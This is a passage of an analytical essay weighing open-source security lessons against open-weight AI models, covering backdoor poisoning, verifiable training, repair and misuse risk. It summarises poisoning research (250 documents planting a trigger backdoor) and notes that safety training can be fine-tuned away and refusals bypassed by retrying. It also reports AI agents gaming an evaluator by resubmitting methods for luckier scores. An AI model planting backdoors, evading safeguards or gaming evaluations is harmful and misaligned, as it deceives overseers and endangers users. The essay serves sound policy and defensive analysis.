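Supporters of openness can fairly credit it for the discovery. Freund had no connection with xz, but because he had the code, he could trace slow logins to the backdoor, and other people could then check his account. However, the slow logins were what alerted him, and nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packages that people downloaded but not in the public repository, where reviewers would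 normally read the code. Openness to contributions also gave the attacker a way in. An employee can sabotage a closed product too, but an employer usually knows who its employees are, and nobody in the project knew who Jia Tan was.

### Getting the fix onto users' machines

OpenSSL's developers released a fix for Heartbleed on the day the bug was announced. The security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers at first and about 300,000 two months later. Anderson noted that most network attacks in his day used flaws that already had a patch. Users can have good reasons to delay installing a patch, since it sometimes breaks a working system.

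A patch also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and built working attacks from more than half of those. Once a project publishes a fix, its users therefore need to install it before someone uses a similar model to build an attack. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) calls fixes "only the beginning" after the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web.

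### Anderson's equivalence result

The five premises concern defenders, but attackers can also read published code. Anderson asked which side gains more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the first version of his argument, he concluded that openness helps both sides equally under reasonable assumptions.

Suppose a program has many faults, and a random test reveals fault *i* with a small probability *Eᵢ*. After *t* tests, the chance that fault *i* is still undiscovered is about e^(−*Eᵢt*). The chance that the next test finds a new fault is the sum, over all the faults, of *Eᵢ*e^(−*Eᵢt*).

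Testers find the common faults early, so after a while mostly rare ones remain. In the appendix to the later paper, Anderson argues that the number of faults with a discovery rate near ε becomes roughly proportional to 1/ε. There are then about as many faults that turn up once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as there are that turn up once in 10,000 to 100,000. If the density is *K*/ε, the sum becomes

∫ ε · (*K*/ε) · e^(−ε*t*) dε = *K*/*t*

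where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the amount of testing halves the rate at which the next person finds a fault.

Now suppose that a company closes the code, and that this makes every outside test λ times less effective. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. After *t* tests the program has had only *t*/λ tests' worth of scrutiny, so a person with the source would find faults at the rate *K*/(*t*/λ). But an attacker without the source works λ times more slowly:

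- Closed: (1/λ) · *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*
- Open: *K*/*t*

If λ is 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing the closed program are equivalent to 2,000 hours of testing the open one. After the same testing time, the closed program therefore contains more faults, but they are harder to find, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The two λs cancel only if all the testing took place without the source. If testers had the source and attackers don't, Anderson's formula gives the attackers a rate of *K*/(λ*t*), so closure is a clear advantage. He expected this advantage to disappear in practice, because dozens of employees and tens of thousands of outsiders might test a large commercial product.

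The same algebra covers a mixture of testers. If employees do *s* hours of testing with the source and honest outsiders do *u* hours, the attacker's rate is *K*/(λ*s* + *u*) when the code is closed and *K*/(*s* + *u*) when it is open. Suppose that 50 employees and 20,000 outsiders each put in 1,000 hours. With λ at 5, closing the code lowers the attacker's rate by about 1%, so Anderson's approximation is very good. But if the outsiders contribute only as many hours as the employees, closing the code cuts the rate to a third of the open-code rate. The tie therefore depends on having many outside testers, which OpenSSL turned out to lack.

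### What breaks the tie

Anderson put "in an ideal world" in his title to draw attention to the exceptions. His result assumes that there are enough faults for statistics to apply, that the faults are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found.

Some of the exceptions favour open code. Programmers may take more care if they know others will read their work, which would lower *K*. Users of open software may also be better at reporting problems. When Anderson wrote, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If testing were proportional to the number of users, Windows should have been far more reliable, so he inferred that better code or better testing compensated for Linux's smaller number of users. This is suggestive, but people may also have tried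 harder to break Windows because an attack on it reached more machines.

He also observed that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, but show several faults as soon as somebody else tries it. Different people try different things. This observation supports Raymond's claim better than a count of reviewers does, because a thousand people who test in the same way may find few faults that the first one missed.

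If a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anybody can search the Linux source to see whether it applies, but testing it against Windows takes more work. Whether this helps attackers or defenders depends on how quickly the maintainers respond. Anderson cites one study of IBM mainframes which found that IBM fixed faults the eighth time somebody reported them.

Faults are not always independent, either. Because few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, related weaknesses accumulated in them for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

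When each fault takes a very long time to find, the attacker has the advantage whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million faults, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, leaving a 99.9% chance that the attacker's fault is not among them. The researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that publishing and fixing such faults could do net harm, because patching makes systems hardly any safer while publication makes unpatched systems trivial to attack.

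### Project Glasswing

AI bug-finding has made it much easier to look for and recognise faults, so the later premises now matter more. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners would use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

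In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's early figures to a security mailing list. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains had grown considerably by November:

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
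| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without this review. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, up from one in sixteen in May. Some of the reports were recent, so the share patched may well rise.

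The dashboard's count of confirmed flaws includes some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, though users may not have installed it.

Anthropic thinks the slow part of securing software is now verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them. Several maintainers said they were severely short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. Organisations with paid staff have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Firefox is open source, so open code does not in itself prevent quick repair. Businesses using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they did not have to rely on volunteers, according to Anthropic.

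Most of these numbers come from the company that sells the models, and critics have found problems with them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected in particular to the lack of detail. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it is not neutral either. By either count, the great majority of reported flaws remained unpatched.

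VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The low number doesn't show that, because the project was meant to find flaws before attackers could use them. The severity ratings are stronger evidence of exaggeration. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Inflated ratings could lead maintainers to spend their time on the wrong flaws.

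Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier post, VulnCheck gave an example from OpenSSL, where the security company AISLE had found a flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. Rescorla's argument assumes that two searchers will rarely find the same flaw. But if defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools will probably find them too, and fixing each one improves security more than he feared.

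In October Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports directly to maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports a trial in which professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better.

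Results at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were more mixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer concluded that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Yet the Russian article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) quotes curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that the scanner helped to find one of the most serious curl vulnerabilities in years. A maintainer may have to read many mistaken reports to find one that matters. Anthropic intends the service for teams that have the capacity to do this, but projects in the position that OpenSSL was in before 2014 are the least likely to have it.

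One remedy is to pay for repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a programme that IBM and Red Hat have backed with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. The companies fixed more than 400 flaws in common Java libraries and adapted the patches to the older versions that customers still run. Although the code is open to everyone, customers get the repairs first. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that users outside the programme have to wait for the public fix, and that the companies have not named the libraries or said how severe the flaws were.

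### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com makes scheduling software and had been open source for five years. On 14 April 2026, a week after the launch of Glasswing, the company closed its main code but kept a separate open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason, saying that AI had changed the threat and the company had to put its customers' data first. Pumfleet conceded that closing the code was not a perfect solution but thought it would reduce the risk.

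FOSS Force called this "security through obscurity", an old term for relying on a secret design, and predicted that it would fail in the age of AI. A reader commented that AI decompilers, which turn finished programs back into readable code, will soon make all software open source in practice. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from closed programs and search it for flaws, and it found ways to crash servers remotely and take control of smartphones. In Anderson's terms, AI is pushing λ towards 1, the point at which an attacker gains nothing from having the source.

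That reply works better for a phone or a browser than for Cal.com's main product. An attacker needs a copy of a program to decompile it, and a company that runs software on its own servers doesn't have to distribute copies. Closing the source does little to protect code that was public until April, since anyone may have saved it, but it hides whatever the company writes or rewrites afterwards. Anderson noted that most faults are in recently added code, so this could be a real benefit.

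The other reply is that open projects share the cost of auditing. The blog WhyOps points out that an AI tool from Gecko Security had found serious flaws in Cal.com's hosted service in January, including a way to take over accounts, and argues that the AI scanning Cal.com feared could also have protected it. The same blog mentions that the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security in March, with money from five technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports another $35 million in credits from Anthropic in August. A closed product can't expect much of this help, but a scheduling application like Cal.com might not have received much anyway, because the help goes first to software that many organisations depend on. OSS Scanner, for instance, favours established projects that matter to infrastructure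 and user security.

Whether Cal.com made the right choice depends mainly on how much testing it does itself. A company with the source can now run the kind of search that found the OpenBSD fault, and if outsiders can't, closing the code gives the company a lead as long as the code stays secret. In the earlier example, employees and outsiders each do 50,000 hours of testing and λ is 5. An attacker finds faults at a rate of *K*/300,000 while the code is closed, and would find them at *K*/100,000 if it had always been open. If somebody steals the closed code, the rate rises to *K*/60,000, which is higher than if the code had always been open because outsiders testing without the source left more faults behind. Kerckhoffs advised building systems that would stay secure after such a theft.

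## Whether outside reviewers can find and fix faults in an open model

Heartbleed and the xz backdoor were faults in code. Once somebody noticed them, a programmer could see what was wrong, rebuild the program to confirm it, and change the code. Zingg and colleagues, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, argue that a reviewer of a language model can do none of this reliably, even when the developer has published the weights, the data and the pipeline. Their paper reviews other people's research, and they expect its conclusions to change as tools improve. Two papers from August and September 2026 already raise some doubt about parts of their argument, one on checking how a model was made and the other on repairing it.

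### Recognising a fault

Some faults, such as flattering users or inventing facts, show up in ordinary use. Reviewers can measure them without understanding the weights, by giving the model thousands of prompts and counting the bad answers. Open weights still help, because reviewers can run as many tests as their budget allows on a copy that the developer cannot change between tests. Open weights also give reviewers the model's probability scores. François and colleagues note that some standard measures of how well a system separates harmful from harmless text require these scores, and that commercial interfaces such as GPT-4's did not provide them.

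A backdoor is much harder to recognise because it doesn't show up in ordinary tests. An attacker also needs very few documents to plant one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a few poisoned documents. At every size, 100 such documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

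For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one part in 620,000. If all documents were about the same length, a reviewer who read them at random and could recognize a poisoned one on sight would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance of finding one. At a minute each, that is about three and a half years of full-time work. Developers often train on far more text. OLMo 2 1B, a small model from Ai2, had a training budget of 4 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many, so the same search would take about 15 times as long.

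A computer can search much faster than a person can read, but somebody has to tell it what to look for. That is easy when a reviewer suspects that a developer trained the model on the answers to a benchmark test, because the reviewer has the test and can search for its questions. A reviewer looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. Zingg and colleagues also cite research in which a model learns a behaviour from poisoned text that contains no description of it, and a theoretical result that a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to the weights.

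The poisoning experiments made models produce gibberish, which is simple to measure and does little harm, so they don't show that serious sabotage is easy. When Souly and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But in another test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, so a backdoor that an outsider plants early may not survive until release. Because weights are hard to interpret, attackers also have trouble predicting exactly what a poisoned document will do to a model.

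Some tools look for poisoning by querying the model, and others by examining its weights. Zingg and colleagues report that both kinds have proved effective but often fail when the poisoning has no trigger. Their paper nevertheless concludes that publishing the data and weights gives no meaningful help in detecting poisoned models. That seems too strong, because outsiders need the weights to use the tools that examine them. The evidence does support the weaker claim that a clean result from such a tool proves little. Attempts to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, as in Google's Gemma Scope, may lead to better tools. François and colleagues expect such work to benefit safety research in the long term.

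A reviewer who finds a backdoor may not be able to tell who put it there. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, so a guilty developer can always claim that a stranger poisoned a page before the developer copied it. Poisoned data is therefore weaker evidence against a developer than malicious source code would be. This makes openness less useful for exposing developers who abuse their position, which was one of its supporters' aims.

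Fully transparent models allow several checks that weights alone do not. With OLMo, or with Apertus, a model from Switzerland, a reviewer can search the training text and read the code that filtered it. The reviewer can also repeat a short stretch of training to see whether the result is roughly right, and can check the code that loads the data for poisoning that works through the selection or order of training documents rather than their content. These checks have gaps. Apertus learned partly from answers that other models had generated and that a language model had helped to score against a document called the Swiss AI Charter. A reviewer can read those answers, but they don't explain why the models wrote or preferred them.

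The many-eyes argument holds only if reviewers can recognise a fault when they see it. In models, they can recognise faults in behaviour they think to test and in text they know to search for. They usually can't recognise a backdoor whose trigger they don't know, even if thousands of them review an open model.

### Whether the published parts belong together

A reviewer who studies the training data also assumes that the developer trained the model on it. A dishonest developer could train a model on poisoned data and publish a clean copy. In software, reproducible builds expose such a switch through a bit-by-bit comparison. Zingg and colleagues suggest that this check also deters cheating, since anybody might run it, and that a developer who faces no such check has much less reason to fear being caught.

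Training doesn't repeat exactly, largely because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digits they keep.

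Each training step computes enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the type of chip. Chips also differ in when they round and how they generate random numbers. Each discrepancy slightly changes the weights from which the next step starts, so the two runs gradually diverge. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine, and few reviewers could afford to retrain a large model anyway.

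Researchers have proposed four ways round this problem:

| Method | What a successful check shows | How far it works | Whom or what the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The training probably went roughly as claimed | Too fragile to rely on | The developer, on anything too small to notice |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The weights came from the stated procedure and data | Too expensive for developers | The cryptography |
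| Verifiable training | The weights came from exactly this data and code | A model of 1.61 billion parameters | The other auditors and the software they share |
| Attested training | A protected chip ran this code on this data | Small models, and fine-tuning of existing ones | The chip's manufacturer |

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data was used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of these checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough. The verifier has to allow some difference because of rounding, and a dishonest developer can hide cheating within that allowance. This is a serious weakness because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

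A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. It would suit a developer who has trained a model on medical records and can't publish them. For now, producing the proof takes far too much computation.

Verifiable training removes the source of the problem by making the arithmetic give the same results on every machine. The largest example is Open-1B, a model from the company Gensyn. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe fixing the order of every sum on every kind of chip. Where chips behave differently, they made every chip match the least capable one. For instance, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes other chips do the same. The software also calculates each random number from a starting value and a position in the sequence,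 and it feeds in the training text in the same order however many machines are running.

After each training step, the software computed a hash of the model's state, a short string that changes if even one bit of the state changes. An auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the hashes. If they match, the published data and code produced that step.

The training run used 400 billion tokens at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one of the H100 chips used for training would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step and more than two years to repeat the run. They therefore propose that many auditors divide the work, as reviewers of open-source software divide the modules of a program.

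How much protection this gives depends on how many training steps people check. If auditors check a random half of the steps, a developer who secretly altered one step has a 50% chance of escaping detection, while a developer who had to alter five has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs several successive updates on poisoned text to learn a backdoor, which would help the auditors. But if only a few enthusiasts take part, matching fingerprints on the few steps they check are weak evidence about the rest of the run.

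Training with the repeatable arithmetic was about five times slower than training with optimised standard software on the same six machines. Partly for that reason, Open-1B trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B and did worse on benchmarks. Zingg and colleagues judge the method not yet efficient enough for the most advanced models. The method also depends on a library called RepOps, which Gensyn owns, so an auditor who distrusts Gensyn would want an independent version. The check covers only pretraining. A company that turned Open-1B into a chatbot would have to make the later training stages repeatable too, because they can also be poisoned.

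An auditor can be certain which documents the model learned from, but working out what it learned from them is as hard as before. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an auditor can be absolutely certain which biases may be present in the model. If somebody hid a backdoor in the published data, every fingerprint would still match. The method catches a developer who used secret data, which is a real advance, but it doesn't make bad data easier to recognise.

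Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to make that problem somewhat easier. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of a large dataset, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which documents the model trains on and in what order. A developer who can't choose the documents might have to plant many more poisoned ones to be sure that enough are selected, which would give reviewers a better chance of spotting them. This doesn't work on its own, because reviewers can't tell whether the developer really used the selected documents. Verifiable training could check this, at least for a small model.

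Another method, attested training, runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that protects its contents from the machine's owner. The chip takes a fingerprint of the code when it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code adds fingerprints of the data that went in and the weights that came out. A user can then compare this signed report with what the developer has published. The user no longer has to trust the developer's account, but does have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the protected area. Members of the public can complete the comparison only if the developer has published everything, so this benefit requires full transparency rather than just open weights. Graphics chips now have these protected areas, as ordinary processors do, so attestation may soon work for larger models.

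For the most advanced models, no method can yet verify that the weights were trained on the data the developer discloses. This affects official inspectors as much as volunteers. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government could carefully examine a model's weights, data and pipeline and still spend part of the audit on material the developer never used. Its approval might then lead people to trust the model more than the audit justified.

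### Repairing a fault

OpenSSL's developers could repair Heartbleed by adding a check on the length of a message. A model has no line of code where a reviewer could add a check against flattery, for example. Developers can fine-tune a model to behave better, or use "unlearning" methods meant to remove particular knowledge. But Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which such methods did not reliably remove a vulnerability and sometimes only made it harder to detect.

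In their view, only retraining the model from scratch can make it certain that a vulnerability has gone. Training Open-1B, which is tiny by current standards, took 48 H100 chips almost a month. It might have taken about a week without the slow arithmetic, but no company will repeat even that each time somebody reports a flaw, and a leading model takes vastly more computing to train. Retraining on cleaner data also does not guarantee good behaviour, because models produce text that was not in their training data and can give dangerous answers that nobody taught them.

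Software companies can also deliver a repair to most users through automatic updates, and they can block a program from running until its user installs the repair. A company that hosts a closed model can change the model for everybody at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who build on the model choose to adopt it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models, so Z.AI had no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The framework adds that many applications may rest on a few base models, in which case one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them.

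People who run a model offline may never hear about an update. Those who have fine-tuned it may find that the update doesn't fit their version or breaks something they rely on. Some people will not want the update. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the person who wants that help will keep the old version. The victims will be people who never used the model, and honest users' updates will not protect them. The owner of a vulnerable web server, by contrast, has a good reason to install a patch, because attackers will otherwise break into that server.

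This makes coordinated disclosure much less useful. A researcher who keeps a flaw quiet for 90 days gives a software company time to protect its users. For a published model, there may be no fix to wait for, or none that the dangerous users will install. A delay can still give companies that run the model as a service time to add a filter, and it may help the developer prepare the next release.

New evidence has weakened Zingg and colleagues' argument most clearly on the difficulty of repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and they worked on small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

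For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. If a separate copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and an evaluator that the agent could not tamper with scored the outcome. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

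(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any of them fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

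On all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases to longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The agents' methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. In a separate trial, a weaker Claude model produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did much of this work at Anthropic, which sells the models they used as research agents.

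These experiments and the studies behind the claim that light retraining doesn't work measured different things. The experiments show that brief training can make a fault much rarer. The earlier studies tested whether a determined person could still bring the fault back after retraining, and often one could. Making a fault rarer can be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to flatter customers less, but not for a company worried about sabotage.

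The agents would also fail against a backdoor, because they improved a model by raising its benchmark scores, and nobody can write a benchmark for a backdoor without knowing what triggers it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that new or rare faults give the agents nothing to work against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if people rely on automated research where results are hard to check, the work may look convincing but contain systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss, which could leave everyone falsely confident in the system. Some of the agents did try to cheat in these experiments. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of the flagged attempts the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

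The code for the experiments is public, so anyone with an open model's weights and a suitable chip could apply such repairs without waiting for the developer, unlike customers of a closed model. A hospital that runs its own model, for example, could make it produce fewer made-up facts. But the hospital would have to hear about the method, have somebody able to apply it, and test the result. It might have to repeat the repair and the testing after each later change, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Tse and colleagues note. Other people would also have to repair the copies they had already downloaded, since nothing would update those automatically.

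So the premise that somebody fixes the fault holds for faults that a benchmark can measure, if "fixes" means "makes rarer". The last premise, that users install the fix before anyone exploits the fault, is much weaker for open models than for software. Careful organisations may install fixes in time, but nobody can make the others do it.

### What defenders of openness can still claim

Supporters of openness can accept much of this and reply that openness has purposes besides repairing today's model. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack. But they argue from the history of computer security that relying on secrecy gives designers a false sense of safety and makes systems weaker over time.

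Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt threat modelling. Security engineers write down which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which it doesn't cover. Users can then tell when the system is the wrong tool, and researchers know which assumptions to test. When researchers broke a cryptographic method called SIDH, they could point out at once that the attack also defeated SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard that relied on it. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers say more about what systems guarantee than about what they don't. Threat modelling is good advice, but a company could follow it without publishing any weights, so it supports disclosing facts about a system more than publishing the system.

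Their case for outside scrutiny applies more directly to open models. They report that the terms of service of many AI products discourage people from looking for flaws, and that some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers met similar hostility before companies began accepting and paying for their reports. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can test the model without using the company's service.

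Openness may also make developers take more care before release, as it may for programmers. That is plausible for the pipeline, which is code, but developers can respond to scrutiny of their training data by withholding it, which is cheaper than cleaning it up. Anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted or personal material, and Zingg and colleagues report that the risk of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less of their data.

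François and colleagues put more weight on safeguards outside the model. They regard safety as a property of the whole system, including the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. An organisation that runs an open model can choose these filters itself, adapt them to its language and users, and avoid unexpected changes from updates it didn't ask for. Filters are an alternative to repairing the weights, but only for organisations that want the protection, because a person with a private copy of the model can leave them off. The tools are also immature. François and colleagues found that many duplicated one another or did not work together, that tests in languages other than English were scarce, and that defences for AI agents were limited.

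The strongest reply is that publishing an attack helps the designers of other systems avoid the same mistake, even if no one repairs the attacked system. Security researchers publish attacks partly for this reason. Zingg and colleagues agree that much of what people know about the weaknesses of language models came from research on open-weight models, and that researchers then applied it to closed ones.

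Souly and colleagues, for example, ran some of their poisoning experiments on Pythia, a fully transparent model from the research group EleutherAI. Because EleutherAI had published the code, checkpoints and internal state of the training process, the researchers could resume training from the halfway point and compare many kinds of poisoning without a complete run for each. They could not have done this with only the finished weights. Developers of open and closed models can now plan their defences knowing that a few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model. People running a model that has already been poisoned benefit much less, because they still have to find out that it is poisoned.

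## What openness gives to attackers and to defenders

People who want to misuse a model do not need to find a fault in it, because what they want is its ability. An open model could therefore be dangerous even if outside reviewers had found and repaired every backdoor. The misuse objection to publishing weights runs as follows:

1. Anyone with suitable hardware who downloads the weights can run the model privately, where nobody can monitor its use.
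2. That person can also alter the model and train away its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot take the model back.
4. If the model can help people do serious harm, publishing it therefore gives them that help permanently.

The second premise is true of most current models. Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests, which changes its answers but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo this training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Most misusers won't have to do this themselves, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model.

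Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

Running and altering the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. People with fewer resources can rent an open model cheaply from a hosting company, but the host may monitor them.

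Safeguards on closed models fail too, but a company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights later if they turn out to be harmless. Once they are published, it can't recall them, even if they prove dangerous.

### Why software is a poor guide to misuse

Attackers could study OpenSSL's published code for a way into computers that ran it. The program itself was the target, so repairing it removed the opportunity. Someone who misuses a language model instead attacks a third party, such as a hospital whose records they want to steal, and no update to the model will protect the hospital.

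Anderson's equivalence result is about attackers and defenders who search the same program, so it doesn't cover misuse. When a criminal misuses a model, the faults that matter are in the target, such as a hospital's software or, for a biological weapon, the human body's defences.

A closer comparison is Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks that both security testers and criminals use. Many security professionals accept such tools because they let defenders test their own systems. But these attacks mostly depend on flaws that somebody can patch, and that may not be true of everything a capable model could help with. The comparison with ordinary software still works when the open model is the target, for instance when somebody plants a backdoor in a model that many companies use.

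### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, publishing a model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if library books already describe the method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that policy should depend on marginal risk, and found that existing research was not good enough to estimate it.

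How much openness helps attackers and defenders depends heavily on how far a release is behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, measured this lag in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. On their index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They think the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release all of their best models.

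If a company publishes a model four months behind the closed frontier, the model on average only matches the best one people can already download, so it adds little risk unless it is cheaper to run or easier to alter. If the company instead publishes a model level with the frontier, the best freely available model improves by about 8 points in a day, and people can privately use abilities they could previously get only through a monitored service. Defenders also lose the four months in which they could have used closed models to prepare.

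People often choose the wrong baseline for this comparison. A closed model that reliably refuses to help with an attack is no substitute for an open model that will help, so pointing out that the closed model already has the same ability isn't enough. Comparing each release only with the one before is also misleading. If eight releases in a row each add one point, none looks dangerous, but together they add as much as the single release that matches the frontier. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and recommend that developers periodically review the total.

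OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security competitions. The altered model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to publish the model. Still, it was right to test the version an attacker might build instead of the one it planned to release.

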